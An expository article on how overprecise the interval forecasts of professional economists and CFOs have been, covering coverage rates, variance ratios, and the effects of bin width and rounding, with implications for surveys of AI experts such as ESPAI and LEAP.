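# What economists' overconfident forecast intervals imply for surveys of AI experts

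## Interval forecasts, how they are checked, and the surveys that collect them

An interval forecast gives a range for a future quantity and the probability that the outcome will fall inside it. For example, a forecaster might give an 80% probability that inflation next year will be between 1.6% and 3.1%. Professional economic forecasters have put probabilities on such ranges since 1968 in the United States and since 1999 in the euro area, so anyone can compare how sure they were with how often they were right. Researchers have surveyed AI experts about capabilities and timelines in a similar way, but for far fewer years, and many of the dates those experts gave have not yet arrived. The economic record is therefore a good place to look for errors to expect in the AI surveys and for ways to correct them.

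### From a histogram to an outcome percentile

The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs the US Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) every quarter. The questionnaire lists ten ranges for next year's inflation, measured by the change in the price index for gross domestic product (GDP), and each forecaster spreads 100 points of probability over them. The ranges below date from 2014 and come from the Philadelphia Fed's *Survey of Professional Forecasters Documentation* (2021). The probabilities are made up to illustrate one forecaster's answer.

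| Inflation next year | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| below 1.0% (three ranges) | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 to 1.4% | 4% | 4% |
| 1.5 to 1.9% | 20% | 24% |
| 2.0 to 2.4% | 40% | 64% |
| 2.5 to 2.9% | 24% | 88% |
| 3.0 to 3.4% | 10% | 98% |
| 3.5 to 3.9% | 2% | 100% |
| 4.0% or more | 0% | 100% |

A full set of probabilities like this is a density forecast. Its running total is the cumulative distribution, F(x), the probability that inflation is at or below x. F is 4% at an inflation rate of 1.5% and 24% at 2.0%. If probability is spread evenly within each range, F reaches 10% at 1.65%, six-twentieths of the way from 1.5% to 2.0%. By the same reasoning, it reaches 90% at 3.1%. The range from 1.65% to 3.1% is the forecaster's central 80% interval, with 10% of the probability on each side.

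Suppose inflation turns out to be 2.8%. F(2.8) is 64 plus three-fifths of 24, or about 78, so the outcome is at the 78th percentile of this forecaster's distribution. This is the outcome percentile, which statisticians call the probability integral transform. An outcome percentile between 10 and 90 is a hit for the 80% interval. Inflation of 3.3% would have been at the 94th percentile, a miss on the high side.

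Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside intervals of a stated probability, so central 80% intervals should contain the outcome 80% of the time over the long run. Calibration is the more general requirement that stated probabilities match how often things happen. Events given a 30% probability should occur 30% of the time, and the percentiles at which outcomes fall in the forecast distributions should be spread evenly from 0 to 100. A forecaster who submitted the historical spread of inflation every year might be well calibrated without telling anyone anything new. Forecasts are therefore also judged on sharpness, the degree to which they concentrate probability on a narrow set of values. Sharpness depends only on the forecast, whereas calibration also depends on the outcomes. The aim is to be as sharp as possible without losing calibration. How sharp that is depends on the horizon,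 the time between making a forecast and the date it refers to, because there is normally more room for surprises over two years than over two months.

A forecaster is overprecise if the distributions she states are narrower than her accuracy warrants. One measure of this is the variance ratio, the average squared forecast error divided by the variance she stated. The distribution in the table has a mean of 2.36% and a variance of about 0.30, or a standard deviation of 0.55 percentage points. If this forecaster's squared errors averaged 0.60 over many years of similar forecasts, the ratio would be 2, and her typical error would be about 1.4 times the size she had allowed for.

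Checking 80% intervals takes many years of forecasts, because even well-calibrated ones miss one time in five. An inflation rate of 3.3% in a single year therefore doesn't show that an interval was badly calibrated. Twenty such intervals for twenty unrelated years should produce about four misses. Six or more misses would occur by chance in about one in five sets of twenty. Ten or more would occur by chance in only about one in 400 sets, so at that point it is more sensible to blame the intervals than luck.

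That arithmetic holds only if the misses are independent. If forty forecasters all miss the same year's inflation, they have mostly missed one event, perhaps an oil shock, and their forty misses provide little more evidence than one would. Checking the intervals therefore requires many years of forecasts, even with a large panel.

### Overprecision, overestimation and overplacement

Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), found that psychologists used "overconfidence" to mean three different things, and illustrated them with a ten-question quiz. A student who believes he got five answers right when he got three has overestimated his performance. A student who believes she came top when half the class beat her has overplaced herself. Overprecision, which makes intervals too narrow, is excessive certainty about where the truth lies. People can be overprecise even about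 doing badly. If a hundred students are each at least 90% sure that they scored below five, and twenty of them scored above five, the group was overprecise.

Overestimation and overplacement both depend on how difficult the task is. On hard tasks people overestimate their own scores but think they did worse than others, and on easy tasks both errors reverse. Moore and Healy attribute this to poor information. People know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so their guesses about themselves stay close to what they expected beforehand, and their guesses about others stay closer still. Overprecision is more persistent. In the studies they reviewed, changing the form of the question increased or reduced overprecision but did not turn it into underprecision, and people's 90% intervals for facts such as the length of the Nile contained the right answer less than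 half the time.

Yes-or-no questions mix overestimation with overprecision. Someone who is too sure that absinthe is a liqueur overestimates both her chance of getting the item right and the precision of her knowledge, and no analysis of that answer can separate the two errors. About three quarters of the overestimation studies that Moore and Healy counted measured confidence item by item in this way. Asking for a range for a numerical quantity avoids the problem, and overconfidence in such a range means overprecision.

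### The economic surveys

The American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research started the US SPF in the last quarter of 1968, and the Philadelphia Fed took it over in 1990. Its panelists forecast as part of their jobs at banks, insurers, manufacturers, consulting firms and universities. Clements, Rich and Tracy (2022), in *Surveys of Professionals*, put the average panel since 1990 at around 40; the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) had 32 respondents. According to the Philadelphia Fed's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the bank sends out the questionnaire on the day the government publishes its first GDP estimate for the previous quarter, and panelists have about ten days to reply. They give point forecasts (single best guesses) for many variables and histograms for a few. The histograms have covered inflation and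 output since the survey began, core inflation (which leaves out food and energy) since 2007, and unemployment since 2009. The inflation histogram had fifteen ranges in 1968, six much wider ones from 1981 and ten from 1992, and has had ten half-point ranges since 2014.

The European Central Bank (ECB) has run its own SPF since January 1999. Just under 60 people answer in an average round, from financial and non-financial institutions mostly in the euro area. They give a point forecast and a histogram for inflation, GDP growth and unemployment in the current calendar year and the next two, and at horizons that move with the survey date, such as one year ahead. Both banks publish individual answers under identification numbers instead of names, so researchers can follow one forecaster for years. In the US data, though, a number sometimes stays with the firm when the person leaves.

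It is less clear how panelists arrive at their answers. In special surveys, most US panelists said they used a mathematical model plus subjective adjustments, and most ECB respondents said their forecasts were based on judgment. Panelists' aims are also uncertain. Clements and colleagues note that a panelist may care less about scoring well than about keeping the outcome comfortably inside the likely range. It is not entirely clear which figure counts as the outcome either, because statistical agencies revise GDP and its price index repeatedly and the questionnaires do not specify which release to forecast.

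The surveys are quarterly, but many of their questions refer to calendar years, so panelists forecast the same year several times. US panelists gave eight successive histograms for inflation in 2016, the first in early 2015 with nearly two years to run and the last in late 2016 with less than a quarter left. Euro area panelists give twelve. The ECB (2026) first asked about 2028 in the opening round of 2026 and will keep asking until that year ends. Repetition lets the central banks see how expectations change as news arrives, and the Philadelphia Fed charts the previous and current probabilities together for this purpose. It complicates checking the forecasts, because a February answer about the current year looks much further ahead than a November one, but it also provides a record of how forecasts were revised from one survey to the next.

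### The AI surveys

The research group AI Impacts runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which goes to people who have recently published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the October 2023 round, which drew 2,778 respondents from six venues. The 2022 round drew 738 from two venues, and an earlier round took place in 2016. For each milestone, a respondent gives three points on a probability distribution over time. Half of the respondents name the years by which they give the milestone a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and the first and last of those years form a central 80% interval. The other half give probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away, so the analysts have to fit a curve to recover an interval. The two wordings produce different answers. The milestones include 39 specific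 tasks, of which each respondent sees four, and two versions of complete automation. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when machines can do every task without human help, at a lower cost than people and to a higher standard. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when machines can outdo people in the same way in every occupation. Both definitions concern feasibility, not adoption. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could manage it in under a year if it chose to, so people could disagree about whether a milestone has been reached.

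The 169 participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) were either experts in particular risks or superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Its subjects included AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute rewarded participants for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, so their answers are less like independent survey responses than ESPAI's are. Much of the tournament concerned long-term risks, but the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

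In June 2025 the same institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose design comes closest to the SPF's. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three waves: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer alongside them. The institute runs a wave of five or six questions roughly every month and plans to continue for at least three years. For a numerical quantity, panelists usually give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The outer two enclose a central 50% interval, which should miss half the time, so its coverage is not directly comparable with that of an 80% interval. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of participation, plus prizes under proper scoring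 rules, which give forecasters the best expected score for reporting what they believe. Each question has written criteria for deciding the outcome. The institute weights the answers to match the pool of invited experts, because some groups replied more readily: 18% of invitees worked at a top AI lab, but only 8% of first-wave respondents did. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, was the first to repeat a question from the first wave, and that 264 experts and superforecasters answered it both times.

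AI Digest, a website of AI explainers, ran a survey open to anyone from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, report 421 respondents after filtering, whom they reached through Twitter, a mailing list and their own networks. The questions were about the end of 2025 and covered the best scores on five benchmarks (research engineering, programming, cybersecurity, computer use and mathematics), OpenAI's ratings of the risks from its own models, the combined revenue of three AI companies, and public concern about technology. OpenAI announced its o3 model partway through, so earlier and later answers can be compared, though they come mostly from different people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that 73% of respondents claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and that four-fifths of those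 had five years of it or less. Every question was optional, and so was the 80% interval. Between 35% and 39% of those who answered a numerical question gave a valid interval, so the intervals that can be checked come from people who chose both to take the survey and to provide one. The AI Futures Project announced a second edition with the same design in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

### Width, bias and revision

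Economists' intervals are often too narrow, but low coverage alone cannot establish that. For example, the earlier forecaster with a stated standard deviation of 0.55 points might find that her 80% intervals, calculated from a normal distribution, catch only about half of the outcomes. Her forecasts could be right on average, with errors twice as large as she allows for. Or her errors could vary exactly as much as she says, but with inflation coming in 0.7 points above her central forecast on average. The variance ratio does not distinguish these explanations, because it is well above 1 in both cases (4 in the first and about 2.6 in the second).

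If the forecaster's errors are twice the stated size, she should double the width of her intervals and leave the centre alone. If her forecasts are biased, meaning that outcomes tend to fall on the same side of the centre, she should raise them by 0.7 points and keep the width. Widening the biased intervals by two-thirds would bring coverage back to 80%, but nearly all the remaining misses would still be outcomes above the interval, and the central forecast would still be too low. The choice of correction matters more for AI timelines. Widening an expert's distribution for the arrival of some capability adds probability to both earlier and later dates, whereas correcting a bias toward late dates moves the whole distribution to earlier dates.

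A forecaster's revisions can be flawed even when neither of these faults shows up in the averages. Suppose her successive forecasts for one calendar year are 2.3%, 2.5%, 2.7% and 2.9%. If she knows in May that she will raise her forecast in August, she has good reason to raise it in May. If f(t) is the mean of her distribution at time t, the expected value of f(t+1) − f(t), given what she knows at t, should be zero. If upward revisions tend to follow upward ones, and downward ones downward, she is revising too little each time and should move further in the direction of the latest revision, by an amount estimated from past ones. If revisions tend to reverse, she should undo part of the latest one. A fixed shift would not help, because the forecasts drift up in some years and down in others, and wider intervals would still have a centre that responds too slowly to news. Survey organisers can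 detect this fault only by asking the same people the same question more than once, which the two central banks have done every quarter for decades and LEAP has done since the spring of 2026.

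## How often outcomes fall inside economists' intervals

The quickest way to check a histogram is to look only at the range the forecaster thought most likely. The forecaster in the earlier table put 40% on inflation between 2.0% and 2.4%, so over many such forecasts the outcome should fall in her most likely range 40% of the time. Campbell and Moore ran this check on the US SPF in *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2024), and The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) gives their results for 16,559 forecasts going back to 1968. They define confidence as the probability a forecaster gives to her most likely range, and count her as correct if the outcome falls in that range. Average confidence was 53%, but forecasters were correct 23% of the time. When they put all 100 points in a single range, they were correct about two-thirds of the time, so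 about a third of the outcomes were ones to which they had given no chance.

The problem is that the hit rate of 23% was 30 points below the forecasters' stated confidence. A forecaster who gave her most likely range a 23% chance would be perfectly calibrated at the same hit rate. To guard against chance findings, Campbell and Moore split the data in half and gave priority to results that held in both halves, according to Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024). They found little sign of a general bias toward optimism. More experienced forecasters were right more often, but they were also more confident, which offset the gain.

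This measure is crude. It depends partly on how wide the questionnaire's ranges are, and it averages forecasts for a year that is nearly over with forecasts for a year that has not begun. Taking each person's highest probability also slightly exaggerates confidence if people fill in histograms loosely, because the highest of several noisy numbers tends to be too high.

### From a variance ratio to coverage

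The variance ratio makes use of the whole histogram, and researchers can calculate it separately for each horizon. Turning it into coverage takes one step. Suppose a forecaster states a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Her errors are also normal and average zero, but their variance is r times the one she stated. Her central 80% interval extends 1.28s on either side of her forecast. Since her errors really have a standard deviation of s√r, the edge of the interval is only 1.28/√r true standard deviations away, and the outcome falls inside with probability

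2Φ(1.28/√r) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. For a 50% interval, 0.67 replaces 1.28, and for a 90% interval 1.64 does.

| Variance ratio r | Coverage of 50% interval | Coverage of 80% interval | Coverage of 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66% | 93% | 98% |
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| 2 | 37% | 64% | 76% |
| 3 | 30% | 54% | 66% |
| 4 | 26% | 48% | 59% |

### Too narrow a year or more ahead, too wide within the year

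Clements (2014), in *Forecast uncertainty—ex Ante and ex Post*, concluded that US panelists are overprecise at horizons of a year or more and underprecise at shorter ones. *Subjective and Ex Post Forecast Uncertainty* (Clements, 2012) gives the figures at each horizon for GDP growth and inflation from 1983 to 2010. Horizons run from eight quarters, for the first survey of the preceding year, down to one, for the last survey of the target year. In the table below, "stated" is the average standard deviation of the panelists' histograms and "actual" is the root-mean-square error of their point forecasts, both in percentage points. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fell inside 90% intervals centred on the point forecasts.

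| Quarters ahead | Growth: stated | Growth: actual | Growth: coverage | Inflation: stated | Inflation: actual | Inflation: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.01 | 1.79 | 61% | 0.85 | 0.97 | 71% |
| 7 | 0.99 | 1.62 | 63% | 0.87 | 1.00 | 76% |
| 6 | 0.95 | 1.63 | 65% | 0.84 | 0.88 | 78% |
| 5 | 0.88 | 1.29 | 64% | 0.78 | 0.78 | 80% |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 77% | 0.73 | 0.57 | 88% |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 90% | 0.70 | 0.40 | 95% |
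| 2 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 91% | 0.61 | 0.31 | 97% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 95% | 0.48 | 0.22 | 96% |

Two years ahead, the 90% intervals for growth contained 61% of outcomes, and the 50% intervals contained 31%. Those figures correspond to a variance ratio between 3 and 4, so 80% intervals would have contained about half of outcomes. One quarter ahead, by contrast, the 50% intervals contained 78% of growth outcomes and 90% of inflation outcomes. Clements notes that in the last survey of a year, panelists' 95% intervals for growth in effect extended a full percentage point on either side of their forecast, when half a point would have been enough.

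Much of the reversal comes from the arithmetic of annual averages. Growth in a calendar year compares that year's average output with the previous year's, so it depends on seven quarterly growth rates. The first quarter of the target year counts most, because a rise in output then lifts all four quarters of that year and none of the year before. If quarterly growth rates were independent and unpredictable, the standard deviation of the forecast error would barely fall during the preceding year. It would still be 83% of its starting level in the first survey of the target year, then drop to 56%, 34% and 15% in the next three. The errors of the panel's average growth forecast shrank about that much, to 18% of their starting level, and those of its inflation forecast shrank to about a quarter. The standard deviations that panelists stated shrank only to 46% for growth and 57% for inflation.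 They started out too small and then shrank too slowly, so about a year before the end of the target year they went from understating the actual errors to overstating them. One explanation Clements offers is that forecasters do not realise how much the early quarters determine the annual figure.

The short-horizon result depends on where the interval is centred. Panelists' point forecasts often differ from the means of their own histograms, and late in the year the point forecasts are closer to the truth. When Clements centred the one-quarter-ahead intervals on the histogram means, the 50% intervals contained 53% of outcomes for both variables, and the 90% intervals contained slightly less than 90%. So the histograms are too wide for how well panelists can forecast at that point, but part of the extra width compensates for histograms that are centred slightly wrong. At long horizons the choice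 of centre makes little difference.

In *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), Marco Del Negro of the New York Fed extended the record to 2022. He calculated the ratio for each forecast and averaged the results at each horizon. For both growth and inflation, the ratio was between 2 and 4 at horizons of one to two years. By the formula, 80% intervals would then contain 48% to 64% of outcomes. At horizons under a year, the ratio was below 1.

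These estimates are imprecise because all the forecasters in a survey are predicting the same outcome, forecasts made two years ahead overlap with those made a year later, and there are only about forty outcomes. Del Negro used error bands that allow for this dependence. For growth, the 90% bands lie entirely above 1 only at seven and eight quarters. For inflation, they include 1 at every horizon, so the evidence that inflation forecasters are overprecise is weak even two years out, although the best estimate suggests they are. The pattern remains when he leaves out the COVID period, but the size of the long-horizon ratio changes with the sample, especially for inflation.

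The ratio also depends on how analysts estimate a variance from each histogram. A panelist's ten numbers fix only a few points on her cumulative distribution. In late 2008, for example, one panelist put 80% on the lowest, open-ended range for inflation in 2009, which doesn't show how far down the distribution went. Analysts usually fit a smooth curve, often a generalized beta distribution, to each histogram separately, and treat every reported zero as exact. *A Bayesian Approach for Inference on Probabilistic Surveys* (Bassetti, Casarin and Del Negro, 2022), the analysis behind Del Negro's figures, instead treats each histogram as a noisy report of an underlying distribution. It allows for panelists who round small probabilities down to zero, and it pools information across panelists with similar answers. The resulting distributions are wider, and long-horizon overprecision is about half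 what the beta curves imply. Halving or doubling the assumed noise did not change the main pattern, and neither did limiting the most extreme ratios.

Campbell and Moore's result is harder to reconcile with the others. If the likeliest range is treated as a central interval, a 53% range that contains 23% of outcomes implies a variance ratio of about 6, higher than Del Negro found at any horizon. Clements's nominal 50% intervals, centred on the histogram means and pooled over all horizons and both variables, contained about 44% of outcomes. Some of the difference may come from the years before 1981, which Clements and Del Negro both left out. The output histograms then referred to nominal output, and the inflation histograms did not always refer to the current and next calendar years, so it is easy to match a forecast with the wrong outcome. This seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. The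 23% is probably best taken as a sign that panelists are overprecise, while Clements and Del Negro are better guides to how much and when.

### What a few bad years do to the average

An average ratio of 3 can result from a few bad years, even if the intervals are the right width in all the others. For example, a forecaster's errors might have exactly the variance she states in 36 years out of 40, and 21 times that variance in four crisis years. The ratio then averages 3, for which the formula gives 54% coverage for her 80% intervals. Their actual coverage is about 74%, because they still hold 80% of outcomes in the 36 ordinary years. The two figures differ because a few huge misses greatly raise the average squared error, but each lowers coverage no more than a near miss does.

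The 2008 financial crisis had a large effect on the growth figures. At a horizon of eight quarters, the panel's average growth forecast had a typical error of 1.61 points, against a stated standard deviation of 1.01, a variance ratio of about 2.5. When Clements dropped the surveys from 2007 onward, the error fell to 1.26 and the stated standard deviation hardly moved, so the ratio fell to about 1.5. The inflation figures barely changed.

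A few crises cannot fully explain the low coverage, however. In the invented example, the 50% intervals would still contain about 46% of outcomes, but the real 50% intervals for growth contained only 31% at eight quarters. That large a shortfall suggests that growth forecasters were overconfident in ordinary years too. Bias explains some of the low coverage, but when Clements removed each forecaster's average error, coverage of the 90% growth intervals centred on the histogram means rose only from 60% to 66%.

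Discarding the crises would also be wrong. A forecaster looking two years ahead should leave some room for a recession she does not expect, and leaving too little is one way of being overprecise. But forty years contain too few crises for anyone to say with much confidence how much room is enough. A few extreme years hardly affect the coverage of 50% intervals, so that coverage can guide how much to widen the middle of a distribution. Any estimate of how much to widen the tails still has to include the crises.

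### Whether the less certain forecasters make larger errors

Panelists in the same survey disagree widely about how uncertain the future is, with some stating a standard deviation for next year's growth below 1 point and others above 2. If those differences reflected real differences in knowledge, a forecaster who stated twice the standard deviation would make errors about twice as large. Del Negro tested this in Liberty Street Economics' *Can Professional Forecasters Predict Uncertain Times?* (2024) by regressing the logarithm of the absolute error on the logarithm of the stated standard deviation. A coefficient of 1 means errors grow in proportion to stated uncertainty, and 0 means the two are unrelated.

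For growth, the coefficient was close to 0 at horizons beyond five quarters. For inflation, it was between 0.2 and 0.5 at the longer horizons. A coefficient of 0.3 means that a forecaster who doubles her stated standard deviation makes errors only about 23% larger. At horizons of three quarters or less, the coefficient was statistically indistinguishable from 1 for both variables. Del Negro finds the near-zero long-horizon coefficient for growth both when comparing forecasters in the same survey and when following the same forecaster over time. Panelists therefore recognise a turbulent period once it has begun, but do not foresee it more than a year ahead. Apart from the COVID recession, Bassetti and colleagues found no rise in average stated uncertainty about growth before recessions, even for the current year. Stated uncertainty about next year's inflation also rose little between 2020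 and 2022, when most panelists were sharply raising their inflation forecasts.

Clements had found no such relationship at any horizon. Among 23 regular panelists, the rank correlation between average stated uncertainty and average error was mostly small. For inflation at the longer horizons it tended to be negative, meaning that the more confident forecasters had larger errors. The two analyses agree about long horizons but differ about short ones, because Clements measured errors from the point forecasts and Bassetti and colleagues measured them from the histogram means. When Bassetti and colleagues used point forecasts instead, their short-horizon relationship disappeared, so that part of their result is less secure.

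If stated uncertainty carries little information, overprecision will be concentrated among the people with narrow histograms. Suppose two forecasters both have an error variance of 1, but one states a variance of 0.5 and the other states 2. Their ratios of error variance to stated variance are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so the pair looks overprecise even though their average stated variance, also 1.25, is too high. Something like this seems to have happened with inflation forecasts at eight quarters. The panel's average stated standard deviation of 0.85 was not far below its typical error of 0.97. By the formula, 90% intervals should have held about 85% of outcomes, but they held 71%. Multiplying everyone's width by the same factor would widen the narrow intervals too little and make the wide ones worse.

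Clements also individually tested panelists who had answered at least ten surveys in the same quarter of the year. For forecasts of next year's growth, 41% of the tests found significant overprecision and 1% significant underprecision. For forecasts of the current year's inflation, 62% found significant underprecision and 2% significant overprecision. The tests averaged 14 observations each, enough to detect only large departures, so a panelist who passed was not necessarily well calibrated.

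### Euro-area forecasters and American finance chiefs

Kenny, Kostka and Masera (2014), in *How Informative are the Subjective Density Forecasts of Macroeconomists?*, checked individual histograms from the ECB's survey for euro-area growth and inflation one and two years ahead. They found that events to which a forecaster had given a probability of zero happened frequently, which they took as evidence of overconfidence. Rounding explains some of this, because a panelist who writes zero may mean 1%, but events with a true probability of 1% should hardly ever happen. The zeros also limit how the histograms can be adjusted afterwards, since multiplying zero by any factor leaves it at zero. In the working-paper version, Kenny, Kostka and Masera (2011) found that finer features of the distributions, such as their skew and the probability in their tails, did not significantly improve the density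 forecasts.

Company executives have the worst coverage on record for a large panel of this kind. Since June 2001, Duke University has asked the chief financial officers (CFOs) of US companies every quarter what the S&P index of American shares will return over the next year. According to McGraw Hill's *Overconfident CFOs*, respondents give a forecast and their 10th and 90th percentiles, which the survey presents as a worst and a best case. They therefore state a central 80% interval directly, without a histogram or fitted curve. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey collected more than 13,300 of these intervals over ten years for *Managerial Miscalibration*, and the actual return fell inside them 36% of the time.

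If the errors were normally distributed and unbiased, coverage of 36% would imply a variance ratio of about 7.5, with typical errors 2.7 times as large as the executives allowed for. There are few independent outcomes, because ten years contain only ten one-year returns that do not overlap, and these include the crash of 2008. But bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because well-calibrated 80% intervals would contain four or fewer of ten independent returns less than once in a hundred times. Ignorance of how much returns vary is also a poor explanation. Annual returns on US shares have historically had a standard deviation of nearly 20 percentage points, and an executive who looked that up would have given an interval about 50 points wide.

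When markets were volatile, the executives lowered their worst case, but not by enough, and their calibration was worst in those periods. Executives who were miscalibrated about the stock market also tended to be miscalibrated about their own firms' prospects, which they presumably knew much more about. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up with 14,800 forecasts over twelve years, found no systematic bias in the central forecasts, so the main fault was that the intervals were too narrow. When an outcome fell outside their interval, executives made the next one wider, but still not wide enough.

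## How the questionnaire changes measured confidence

The finance chiefs stated their intervals directly, but most of the evidence about economic forecasters comes from histograms in which the survey organisers choose the ranges, called bins. The most serious objection to the overconfidence finding is that panelists' stated uncertainty may depend on the bins they are given. If it does, some of the overprecision that Clements and Del Negro measured may come from the questionnaire rather than from the panelists' beliefs.

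### What happened when the Philadelphia Fed halved the bins

At the start of 2014 the Philadelphia Fed narrowed its bins for GDP-price inflation from one percentage point to half a point. *Uncertainty measures from partially rounded probabilistic forecast surveys* (Glas and Hartmann, 2022) found that panelists used four bins on average before the change and five afterwards. Their histograms went from covering about four points of inflation to about two and a half. A panelist with a fixed range of outcomes in mind would have needed about twice as many bins to cover it after the change.

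*Survey Design and Professional Forecasters* (Knüppel and Pavlova, 2026), a discussion paper from the German research institute ZEW, tests whether forecasters became surer about GDP-price inflation because of the new bins or because inflation had become easier to predict. It compares those forecasts with forecasts of two measures of core inflation, for which the US SPF has collected histograms since 2007 and whose bins the Philadelphia Fed did not change in 2014. Knüppel and Pavlova took every individual histogram from 1981 to early 2025, from about 32 forecasters a quarter, and averaged the variances across the panel. A search for breaks at unknown dates found one in early 2014 for GDP-price inflation, in both the current-year and next-year forecasts, but none at that date for core inflation. The volatility of actual inflation did not shift then either. Between 2010 and 2019, the stated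 standard deviations for core inflation differed by only 0.01 points on average after the change. It is hard to think of an event that would have made forecasters much surer about one measure of inflation but not the other two, so the new bins are the likely cause.

To estimate the size of the effect, Knüppel and Pavlova assume that

σ = c·x^γ,

where σ is the stated standard deviation, x is the bin width and c depends on the horizon. If panelists faithfully copy a fixed belief into whatever bins they receive, γ is 0. If they always fill the same number of bins, γ is 1. Someone who settles on 20%, 65% and 15% before looking at how wide the bins are would behave in this second way. The estimate is 0.56, with a standard error of about 0.03, and other sample periods give values from 0.47 to 0.58. Halving the bins therefore multiplies the stated standard deviation by 0.68, a cut of about a third.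 A mixture of faithful copiers and bin counters could produce the same average, but separate estimates for 46 panelists form a single hump around 0.6, so most people seem to do something in between.

In nearly all earlier studies, researchers assumed that γ was 0. Knüppel and Pavlova write that conclusions from such studies "might often be spurious", and they list Clements's work on over- and underconfidence among the examples. Bin width changes the stated variance in a variance ratio, but they assume it doesn't change the squared errors. Halving the bin width more than doubles the ratio even if nobody's forecasts get worse.

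They also calculate the bin width at which stated uncertainty would have matched the panel's errors. Eight quarters ahead it is 2.05 points for inflation and 2.65 for growth, and two quarters ahead it is 0.82 and 0.76. Dividing the matching width by the actual width and raising the result to the power 2γ gives the variance ratio that the panel would show with other bins:

| Forecast | Half-point bins | One-point bins | Two-point bins |
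|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, 8 quarters ahead | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Inflation, 2 quarters ahead | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Growth, 8 quarters ahead | 6.5 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Growth, 2 quarters ahead | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Since 1981, the US survey has used bins of two points, one point and half a point for inflation, and of two points and one point for growth. Two-year-ahead inflation forecasters look badly overprecise with half-point bins and well calibrated with two-point bins. The growth rows are less certain because they use an elasticity estimated from inflation. A change in 1992 gives some support for using it. The Philadelphia Fed cut both sets of bins from two points to one, and stated uncertainty fell for both variables. Adjusting for bin width with the same elasticity removes the visible drop.

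Until 2014, the US survey's bins for inflation and growth were twice as wide as the ECB's, but Glas and Hartmann found that panelists used a similar number of bins in both surveys. US panelists therefore stated more uncertainty, which made them look better calibrated. For unemployment, where both surveys had half-point bins, stated uncertainty was about the same.

### One belief in three sets of bins

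Bin width affects measured confidence partly through arithmetic. Suppose a forecaster's belief about inflation is a normal distribution with a mean of 2.25% and a standard deviation of 0.40 percentage points, and she reports the exact probability of every bin. A researcher who sees only the histogram can either assign all of each bin's probability to its midpoint or fit a curve.

| Bin width | Probabilities she reports | Standard deviation from midpoints | Standard deviation from a fitted curve |
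|---|---|---|---|
| Half a point, from 1.0% | 3%, 24%, 47%, 24%, 3% | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| One point, from 1.0% | 27%, 70%, 3% | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Two points, from 0% | 27%, 73% | 0.88 | 0.64 |

Her belief is the same in every row, but the standard deviation calculated by the midpoint method doubles from the narrowest bins to the widest. Fitting a normal curve recovers the true 0.40 if there are at least three bins. With only two bins, divided at 2%, infinitely many combinations of mean and spread fit her answers, so researchers usually fit a symmetric triangle instead, which gives 0.64.

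This arithmetic explains little of what happened in 2014. Knüppel and Pavlova fitted normal curves to all histograms with three or more bins, and stated uncertainty still fell by a third. They also cite Lahiri and Wang, who merged narrow bins into wide ones after the fact and found only minor effects. Most of the fall must have come from the panelists' answers. A panelist who always writes 25%, 50% and 25% has a standard deviation of 0.37 with half-point bins and 0.74 with one-point bins, and a researcher can't tell from a fitted curve which one she believes.

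### Rounding and nearly empty histograms

Between 74% and 79% of the histograms in the two central banks' surveys consist mostly of multiples of five. Glas and Hartmann compared these rounded histograms with the rest, using forecasts from 1999 to 2017. The rounded histograms spread probability over about four bins, compared with about eight for the others, and had about half the variance. At horizons of a year or more, the variance ratios of the unrounded histograms were much closer to 1. At shorter horizons, the two groups had similar ratios.

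Rounding can shrink a histogram, because a 2% chance in the tail becomes zero, but this effect is far too small to explain the gap between forecasters who round and those who don't. When Glas and Hartmann rounded the unrounded histograms to multiples of five, the average variance fell by only 7% to 11%. Rounding is mostly a marker for something else, possibly the use of judgment instead of a model. When the ECB asked its panelists in 2008, 79% said their probabilities came from judgment, about the same as the share who rounded. The ECB does not publish those individual answers, so outsiders can't check whether the panelists who used judgment were the ones who rounded. If they were, the rounders' narrow histograms may be a real case of overprecision, since a model produces tail probabilities automatically and a person using judgment has to remember to include them.

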